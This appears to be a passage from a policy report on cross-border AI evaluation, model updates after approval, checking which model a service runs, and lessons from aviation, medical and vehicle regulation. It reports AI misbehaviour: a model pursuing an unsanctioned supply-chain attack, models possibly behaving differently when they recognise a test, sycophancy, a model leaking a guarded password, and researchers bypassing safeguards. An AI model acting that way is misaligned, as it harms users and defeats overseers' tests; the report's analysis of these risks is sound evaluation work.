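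B needs the logs because a total score can't show whether the test itself was broken. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. Both models failed another task on all ten attempts. According to the logs, that task involved an attempt to download a file that the test environment couldn't reach, although the testers could open it in an ordinary browser. The testers found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models might have found a way around the faults, but the scores may still have made these two look less dangerous than they were.

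Logs can also prevent the opposite mistake of blaming a low token limit for a model's own weakness. Doubling Model E's token limit on Cybench barely helped, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Its logs from the other benchmark often showed it repeating a plan that had already failed.

The country that ran the tests might reasonably refuse to share everything, since the log of a successful attack can teach others to repeat it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* presents reporting principles that Canada's institute has proposed, meant to make results comparable. The institute favors as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive details, such as test data on chemical and biological weapons or ways to bypass safeguards, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's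 AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

### When the language changes

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, privacy violations or breaches of intellectual property, and others were attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. People fluent in each language judged the answers and, on average, accepted about 85% of one model's and 74% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result.

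Some of the gaps behind those averages are larger. In its own tests, Japan's institute tricked one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Overall safety in French was within about one point of English, but only because both models did 8 to 10 points worse in French on the trick prompts and 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information. On privacy, results in English were worse than in several other languages.

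In the third exercise, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English and about 35% overall, but only one of the two models did better in English. The pass rate measured competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by using a tool incorrectly. Translation also caused some failures. For example, a tool might not work if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. With 156 tasks per language, a gap of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

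Even the same answers can get different marks. Institutes often use a second language model to mark answers because there are too many for people to read. In the second exercise, this automated judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In tests of agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The judge marked its answer as safe, although the model refused to reveal the password and then disclosed it by saying that it wasn't "Delta012".

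The automated judges were usually more lenient than human markers, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Human markers also disagree with each other. When the models gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the English marker thought the answer had too little detail to be useful, while the French marker thought it had enough. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary work, partly because automated and human markers may assess a task and its context differently.

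### Risks that travel and risks that don't

A model that can find flaws in hospital software in one country can find them in another, so a host country can make good use of the home country's hacking tests if it knows which version of the model was tested, with what settings, and how much effort went into the tests. The same is true of tests for most other dangerous technical knowledge.

Safeguards against that kind of misuse are harder to assess from abroad. An attacker can write in whichever language the filters handle worst, wherever the victim lives. If A tests its filters only in English, it may leave its own hospitals exposed to an attacker who writes in Japanese. A therefore has a selfish reason to welcome B's language tests, even if it gives no weight to harm in B.

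Other risks depend on where people use the model. One model was asked in English and Farsi about a neighbor making unlicensed guns. The English answer was to avoid direct contact and report the neighbor to the authorities, while the Farsi answer suggested talking to the neighbor. An English test would have missed this difference, and a literal translation of the test might have too, because the exercise used formal Farsi and people often write to chatbots informally.

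Local law can make a test question invalid. One prompt, meant to catch models helping with copyright infringement, involved T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Canada's markers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, fifty years after the end of the year Eliot died. A refusal would have looked responsible to a foreign tester, even though the request was legal in Canada.

C's lawyers could contribute by reading a few hundred of the model's answers and marking which ones break C's law, even though they can't run a hacking test. They would need the answers themselves, but the notice from A would normally contain only a summary.

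### What the institutes agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarizes the first points of agreement that the network listed in February 2026. The network agreed that evaluators should say in advance what they want to find out, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures.

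In its fuller guidance, which followed in July, NAAIMES advises evaluators to mark every model's answers the same way but lets them adapt the prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. B therefore shouldn't dismiss A's results just because A used different prompts for different models. Evaluators should develop their prompts on one set of questions and report scores from another, because prompts tuned to particular questions may exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere. They should also keep complete logs and record the model version, hosting company, settings and exact version of the test code.

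All this would make A's report much easier to check, but the guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, so it doesn't cover B's finding about the filters. It also excludes agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, and whether a model makes a person better at a harmful task. It doesn't explain how to interpret results, so two countries could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

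The members haven't settled what an evaluator with little money should test first, or whether a cheaper version of a test is good enough. In February they also disagreed about how flexible a standard report should be and had no agreed method for testing whole systems instead of models. Since then, the French institute has suggested starting with the decision a test is meant to inform and running light tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute has written about testing systems in realistic conditions. The network plans to work on agents next.

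### A good result may not hold

A model may refuse a harmful request and then comply with a very similar one. Seah and colleagues saw this in the third exercise and found no clear link to how detailed the instructions were. The fraud and leak scores came from a single run for each model and language, so these scores couldn't show how often a model would change its behavior on the same task.

A single run is especially weak evidence about a safeguard, because an attacker chooses how many times to try. Suppose a filter blocks 97% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. The chance that it blocks all 20 attempts is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so an attacker who tries 20 times would get through at least once nearly half the time. A could truthfully report the 97% figure and still leave B far too confident in the filter.

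Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Some agents in the third exercise identified their surroundings as simulated. One went ahead with a task that involved inventing a false identity, then advised using such simulations responsibly.

The behavior testers look for can be serious. In October 2026 UK AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other programs depend on. If a newer model attacked less often in the same situation, it might be better behaved, or it might be holding back because it recognized a test. B couldn't tell which from the lower attack rate alone.

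Because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence for a host country than a bad one. If home country A finds a model attacking someone's software, host country B has good reason to worry whether or not the model suspected a test. If A finds no problem, as Souly and colleagues found none when they looked for sabotage, B should ask how closely the test resembled real use. NAAIMES wants evaluators to report any comments a model makes about being tested, but warns that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A second test in B would add little reassurance if it looked as artificial as A's.

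### Accrediting the testers

A national accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and records to confirm that it can carry out particular kinds of test properly. Accreditation doesn't assess the products the laboratory tests. These bodies have agreements to accept each other's checks, so a laboratory doesn't need a new inspection for every country that uses its results.

An agreement of this kind for AI could assure B that A's testers are qualified, keep good logs and record which model they used. This would be especially valuable if private laboratories did much of the testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, calls for qualified examiners. It also argues that standardized evaluations could make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders, even if some countries require the tests and others leave them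 voluntary.

An accredited laboratory could test a model's filters competently in English but never test them in another language. Accreditation also doesn't guarantee that the developer sells the model the laboratory tested. PIP filled its breast implants with the wrong silicone even though its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, was officially designated. B could also trust A's laboratory completely but refuse the model because B's law is stricter.

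Accreditors also need an agreed method against which to judge a laboratory. When NIST, the American standards institute, introduced its draft guidance on automated tests, it said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Even the vocabulary varies. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that two teams can mean quite different things when they call a system robust.

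Few countries are ready for mutual recognition. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (November 2026) compared 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, using public information up to the end of August. Fourteen had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, aligning standards and sharing evaluation methods. More than 40% (at least ten) had them for independent verification. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had them for recognizing each other's certification, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders.

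Even seven is probably too generous for frontier AI, since a country can score well here without accepting any foreign test of a model.

B can gain some confidence without waiting for an agreement. Its institute could rerun 50 of A's test tasks with the same prompts, settings and marking. For a score near 50%, chance could move B's result by about 14 percentage points either way, so only a large difference would be informative. It might mean that A had tested a different version of the model or a badly hosted copy. Matching scores wouldn't show whether A's tests had missed something, so B's staff would do better to spend most of their time on tests that A hasn't run.

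## What breaks when a model keeps changing after approval?

Developers keep changing an AI service after its evaluation, often without changing its name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that many safety findings about hosted AI therefore apply to a label instead of a system that anyone can identify later. A software auditor can name the exact file she examined, but someone who selects a model by name gets whatever combination of parts the developer is running that day.

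| Part | What it does | Example of a change or fault under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in April 2025 |
| System instructions | Tell the model how to behave before the user types anything | Old instructions returned to Grok in July 2025 |
| Filters | Block or divert some requests and answers | Anthropic added a stricter filter to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 |
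| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs | Grok 4's web search found a meme about Grok in July 2025 |
| Memory and history | Carry earlier material into the current conversation | A bug deleted earlier reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026 |
| Reasoning settings | Control how long the model works on an answer | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default in March 2026 |
| Routing | Sends each request to a particular model or server | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers in August 2025 |
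| Serving software and hardware | Run the weights | A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025 |

A model's behavior can change even if the developer does nothing. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by editing the system instructions.

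### One model, several products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 went to selected cyberdefenders with some safeguards lifted. If a user asked Fable 5 for help with hacking or most kinds of biology, a filter sent the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A certificate for the weights alone would have covered both products, although Anthropic had designed only Mythos 5 to help people exploit software flaws.

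The finished product was also hard to test because, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model or a lesser one under the same name. For one subject, Anthropic hid the difference deliberately. Willison (2026) quotes the company's technical documentation, which said that Fable 5 would be less effective at developing frontier AI models and that users wouldn't see this safeguard working. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic abandoned the hidden restriction a day after launch, following a backlash from researchers. Until then, an evaluator testing Fable 5 on AI research would have measured a deliberately weakened model without being able to see the restriction.

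The filters then changed at least twice in two months. The US government restricted foreign access on June 12, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Britain's institute had made progress toward a general way to bypass the original safeguards, but anyone relying on that finding in July would have needed to know whether the method still worked.

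Anthropic updated the biology filter on its own services on August 6, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms "to follow", according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Two scientists in country B could have asked Fable 5 the same question on the same day and had it checked by different filters because they bought access from different companies. Biology questions that the filter diverted now went to a newer model, Opus 5, while diverted hacking requests still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically by default, but developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got no substitute answer unless they had set up the switch themselves.

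To describe what users got, an approval would have to specify the filters, the substitute models and the sales channel as well as the weights.

### Faults that end before the review does

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

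OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A home authority that tested mainly for hacking ability would probably have passed it too.

A change to a model's instructions can make it behave badly even if its weights stay the same. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an xAI update restored old instructions for Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on X. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok began praising Hitler and echoing extremist posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. By then users were already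 complaining about another instruction, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

Notice rules depend on the developer knowing about a change and deciding to make it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on modified instructions on X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees, who would probably not have notified the home authority.

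Claude's performance problems in August and September 2025 were also accidental. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A server setting corrupted some answers from three models, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so a fault could affect only some users. The routing fix also reached platforms at different times, arriving on Google's cloud platform on September 16 and Amazon's on September 18, according to FAUN.dev.

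In spring 2026 three more changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing revealed no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had also been using different builds of the tool from the public. Meanwhile a user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude was doing less research before editing code. A host authority with access to ordinary users' records might notice such a change sooner than one that relies on the developer's tests.

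| Incident | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weights | About 5 days in April 2025 |
| Grok | Instructions | 16 hours in July 2025 |
| Claude service faults | Routing and serving software | Several weeks, ending September 18, 2025 |
| Claude Code, reasoning effort | Default setting | 34 days, March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Conversation history | 15 days, March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
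| Claude Code, short answers | Instructions | 4 days, April 16 to 20, 2026 |

Each of these problems ended within seven weeks. If the home authority had taken three weeks to test each change and host countries had then been given four weeks to comment, each review would have finished after the developer had fixed the fault.

### Seven weeks behind

The same seven weeks matter for ordinary updates. If the developer can release a new version without waiting, people use it for seven weeks before the review ends. The share of time in which they use a fully reviewed version is:

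1 − 7 ÷ (weeks between updates)

If updates come every seven weeks or faster, the share is zero.

| Weeks between updates | Share of time fully reviewed |
|---|---|
| 26 | 73% |
| 13 | 46% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 8 | 13% |
| 6 | 0% |

Leading developers are near the bottom of this table. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on April 16, and by June 9 it had both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the market. These examples include only changes that got a new name or that the developer considered major. Fable 5's filters also changed about three weeks after launch and again five weeks later.

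On a six-week cycle, each version leaves service a week before its review ends. Half of the time, the home authority would have finished testing the version in service, but the hosts would always be commenting on a version about to be replaced. Five developers on this cycle would send each host about 43 files a year, with three or four open for comment at any moment. B's institute might keep up if it did little else, but C's small office of lawyers couldn't.

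Reviewing only one update in five would reduce the load to about nine files a year. Full reviews would then start every 30 weeks. If each approval also covered the next four updates, users would have an approved service for 23 of those 30 weeks, or 77% of the time. That figure is misleading, because the version under review would still leave service after six weeks, before the authorities had finished reviewing it. During the approved weeks, users would have only the four later updates, which the authorities would not have reviewed, so the arrangement would depend on those updates being harmless.

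### Small changes add up

Suppose an update requires a new review only if it lowers the model's refusal rate for harmful requests by at least 2 percentage points. A developer makes ten updates, each of which lowers the rate by 1.5 points. None triggers a review, but together they lower the rate from 97% to 82%, so the model answers six times as many harmful requests as before. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts would now succeed at least once about 98% of the time, up from nearly half the time.

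This can happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid review. Each update might make the model a little more helpful to honest users, and each loss might seem acceptable in exchange. Comparing every new version with the last fully reviewed one, instead of the version just before it, would catch the problem at the second update, when the total loss reached 3 points.

Detecting such small differences requires a large test. An authority would need a separate random sample of about 2,500 harmful requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 97% to 95.5%. The international network's joint test of safeguards used 699 prompts in English. A test of that size would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the drop.

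Changes can also interact. OpenAI thought each part of its GPT-4o update looked beneficial separately, but that the parts together may have made the model sycophantic. Anthropic found that the instruction to keep answers short, combined with other changes to the instructions, hurt Claude Code's work. Testing each change separately could miss both problems, so somebody has to test the finished combination.

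### Why not hold every release?

A government could forbid developers to release any update until its review ends. This would close the gap completely, and it might be worthwhile for a new model with much stronger hacking abilities. But on a six-week cycle, users would always be running a version between 7 and 13 weeks old. That delay is a serious problem when an update fixes a security hole, though it hardly matters when the update improves the model's tone.

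In the most severe cases, such as when attackers are bypassing a model's safeguards to target power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start deploying fixes as soon as it confirms the danger. Holding a fix for seven weeks would let the attackers keep using the flaw during that time, and describing the flaw in a notice to twenty governments would make a leak more likely.

Holding every change could even prolong a mistake that the reviewers had missed. OpenAI's own tests failed to stop the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and a government might have approved it too. If restoring the previous version had counted as a new release, users would have had the sycophantic one for seven weeks instead of five days. An exception could let developers return to an approved version at any time, provided they restored its instructions and filters along with its weights.

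New fixes are harder to exempt because they can have side effects. Fable 5's July filter closed a loophole but interfered with more ordinary programming. Authorities could let urgent fixes go out immediately and review them afterward, but developers would then have a reason to call every update urgent. A legal test would have to separate changes that can go ahead from those that must wait.

### Checking which model is running

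A host needs a way to tell whether the model its residents use is the one the home authority approved. The simplest check uses a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. The home authority could put the hash of the model's weights in its certificate, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could check that their copy's hash matched.

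A hash is much less useful when the model runs on the developer's servers, because B never sees the file. The developer could publish the right hash and run something else. A hash of the weights alone also wouldn't have changed when xAI altered Grok's instructions or Anthropic updated Fable 5's filters, so the certificate would need hashes for those parts too.

Labels from the developer haven't solved this. OpenAI has attached a "system fingerprint" to some answers, meant to identify the setup that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March 11 and May 10, 2026. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, even the names that included a date, which is supposed to mean a fixed version. A new fingerprint may reflect only a different server, and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what a fingerprint covers.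 If B treated each new fingerprint as a change to the model, it would get dozens of alarms for every name.

B can instead compare the model's answers with those of the approved version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that works in four steps:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the online service.
2. Measure how often the answers have the same piece of text in the same position, both within each set and between the two sets.
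3. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
4. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, conclude that the service is running something different.

In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing" checked 31 online services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar. If the method wrongly flagged 5% of faithful services, the rate allowed in the paper's simulations, chance would explain only one or two of the 11. A difference wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the companies may have compressed the weights to save money or added a hidden mark to the text. But some services differed from the original more than a different model would have.

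Repeated checks have since become much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request a single token and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. At GPT-4.1's price, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. They could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the services Chauvin and colleagues could reach return those probabilities.

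*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes without the probabilities. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives only one of them. An unchanged model would still give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method uses up to five such prompts. If each is an even tie, all five would appear to change by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

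Researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, the hosting company confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per service per year, which even C could afford. However, most of the services were cheap, and the method failed on two that hid the model's reasoning.

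B can use these methods to detect that something changed, but not to judge whether the change matters. They can also miss important changes. A filter that acts only on hacking requests would probably not change the answer to a harmless one-word prompt, so B would still need to repeat its own tests of harmful requests. For a closed model, B would also need trustworthy answers for comparison, such as those A's authority had collected from the approved version. And a developer who knew B's test prompts could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest making the tests look like ordinary traffic, with varied accounts and locations.

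Residents may not be using the official service. Where a developer doesn't sell access, people often buy it from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 models sold this way failed a test of whether they were the model advertised. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A approved none of those substitutes, and passing one check wouldn't show that a reseller was still supplying the advertised model a month later.

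Attestation provides stronger evidence. The developer runs the model in a protected part of a chip, which signs a statement identifying the software and weights loaded there. If the developer includes the instructions and filters in what the chip measures, changing any of them changes the statement. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that recent Nvidia chips can do this with little loss of speed, though users then have to trust the chip's maker instead of the AI company. Attestation also needs the developer's cooperation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this kind of attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, both of which Anthropic uses to run Claude.

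Song's own system replaces trust in the chip with a mathematical proof. The developer publishes a sealed commitment to the weights, hidden instructions and other settings. After each answer, a separate program checks random samples of the computation against that commitment and produces a proof that reveals none of those secrets. Anyone can verify the proof on an ordinary computer in about a hundredth of a second. Producing a proof took about 450 seconds of chip time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

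The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. At the default setting, a developer could replace just under half of the computation without being detected. Stricter settings need more samples, and the work increases roughly in proportion. The first version doesn't cover separate filter models, so proving that Fable 5 ran with its approved filters would require another commitment for each filter.

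## How do other approval systems handle changes, and would their rules suit AI models?

When developers update their models faster than governments can review the updates, someone has to decide which updates need review. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars already face this problem. They sort changes by size, let approved companies sign off on small ones, agree on some changes in advance, or check how a company manages its updates.

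Suppose the developer in country A wants to make three changes to its certified model:

- **A filter fix.** The developer has retrained a filter to catch the harmful requests that B's institute found it missing.
- **An online tool.** The model could use it to fill in forms, send email and buy things.
- **A retrained version.** The developer has trained the weights further to improve the model's programming and will keep the same name.

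### Sorting changes by size

US aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in eCFR, an online copy of the federal regulations, defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is major. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and tell the FAA how it showed this.

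An aircraft manufacturer must normally meet the rules in force when it applies to change a design. It can use older rules if the change doesn't affect the part in question, if newer rules would add little safety or be impractical, or if the FAA finds the whole change not "significant". A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. These exceptions can let a manufacturer keep updating a design for a long time. For example, the FAA certified the 737 MAX as a change to an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer needs a new certificate only if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

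The FAA considers all previous relevant design changes when it judges whether a new change is significant, and its guidance (FAA, 2022) covers the cumulative effects of sequential changes. A similar rule for AI would catch ten small updates that together made a model much less safe.

Aviation's rules would handle the online tool well. A's authority certified a model that only answers questions, so the assumptions behind its certificate would no longer hold. The retrained version might well need a new certificate, because further training can affect almost anything the model does. But the filter fix would also count as major, since it is meant to have an appreciable effect on safety. A's authority could exempt improvements, but someone would first have to establish that the fix was an improvement, because fixes can have side effects, as Fable 5's July filter did.

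### Letting the company sign off small changes

According to the FAA, the manufacturer that holds an aircraft's certificate in the United States classifies its own changes, and some applicants can approve minor ones before sending in any data. EASA lets companies with a design organization approval classify changes and approve minor ones under procedures it has accepted. To get this approval, a company must show that it controls its design work properly, that someone other than the designer checks each design against the rules, and that it monitors whether this system works.

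An AI developer with this kind of approval could release the filter fix the same day if the rules classed it as minor. The online tool and the retrained version would still go to A's authority, unless the developer wrongly classed them as minor to avoid the wait.

The method depends on employees who can refuse to sign. The review of the 737 MAX found that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the staff who did this work. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve new members of manufacturers' certification units individually. American AI companies have promised to form internal safety teams by the end of December 2026, but none of their published commitments gives the government a say in who joins. The OpenAI testers who had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might have stopped it if they'd had a legal power to withhold approval, though they might also have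 signed because the test scores were good.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That doesn't suit AI devices, which manufacturers want to keep improving. In 2019 the agency proposed letting manufacturers submit a change-control plan with the device, and Congress put such plans into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

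1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans and how the changed device should perform.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks set in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

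The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Later, the manufacturer can release a listed change without asking the FDA again, provided it follows the protocol and keeps a record. If the updated device misses a pass mark, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Releasing it anyway would generally break the law, and the FDA could try to seize the device. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

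Fibresolve, an authorized example, helps doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only a chest scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first when some of this information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

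Under the plan, the new version could be at most 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure, allowing for chance. It passed easily, although its gains were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair, but if the company tested every future update on those 300 people, it could end up choosing changes that happened to suit them.

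Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had one. Of those plans, 72% reported all four elements the researchers looked for, so a foreign regulator couldn't always learn what the FDA had agreed to. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, since together they would leave only 15 plans among the 626 devices from 2023 and 2025.

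A plan would suit the filter fix very well. A's authority could let the developer retrain the filter whenever it liked, as long as each new version blocked at least as many harmful requests in twenty languages without blocking many more harmless ones. B could comment once, on the plan, and have its language included. The pass marks would need to be set carefully, because with Fibresolve's 10-point margin, a filter that blocked 97% of harmful requests could fall to almost 87%, letting through more than four times as many.

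The retrained version would fit only if the plan had described that kind of training and how to test the result. The online tool probably wouldn't fit, because changes under an FDA plan must stay within the device's intended use, as Healthcare Dive explains. The EU is considering similar plans for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that they would cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that foreseeing them is often impossible with innovative AI. Frontier developers would have the same problem, because they often discover what a new version can do only after training it.

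### Approving the update process

UN Regulation 156 covers vehicles that can receive software updates. A carmaker first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority or a testing organization it has designated audits the system before the authority issues the certificate, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

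The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check the system at any time. The official text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), lists what the carmaker must work out and record for each update. It has to determine whether the update:

- affects any system that an authority has approved
- adds, changes or switches on a function that wasn't available at approval
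- makes the earlier test results out of date

Some vehicles also carry a version identifier, called an RXSWIN, for the software relevant to one UN regulation, such as the rules on steering. Inspectors can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register of the software versions each identifier covers, with hashes or similar codes for checking them.

The identifier must change when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. This makes it more useful to a regulator than OpenAI's fingerprints, which can change when nothing important has happened. A similar identifier for AI models could cover the weights, instructions, filters and tools together. But an inspector in country B can read a car's identifier by plugging in a device, while a hosted model stays on the developer's servers. B would have to trust the developer or use one of the technical checks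 for identifying a model.

The list of questions works well for all three changes. The developer would have to record that the online tool adds a function and that further training makes the old test results outdated. It would also have to assess the filter fix, since A's authority approved the filters. The weakness is that the developer answers the questions itself. The Dutch authority decided that Tesla's November update didn't require amending its approval, but an authority can decide this only for updates it knows about.

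Dividing approval work between countries also causes problems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, Germany proposed in March 2026 that the same authority certify the update system and approve the vehicle. Germany had found a case in which two authorities split these tasks, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Britain objected that the change would have huge consequences for carmakers that use several authorities, and suggested better information exchange instead. The same dispute could arise if A certified an AI developer's update process and B approved the model for its own residents.

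### Rules that already apply to AI

The EU's AI Act combines the first and third methods for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented don't count, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. In 2023, American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles for such advance plans in medicine, which might help one country judge another's plans.

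General-purpose models have separate rules. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties. It usually does so if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. When the original developer retrains its own model, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the threshold wouldn't apply to any of the three changes in the example.

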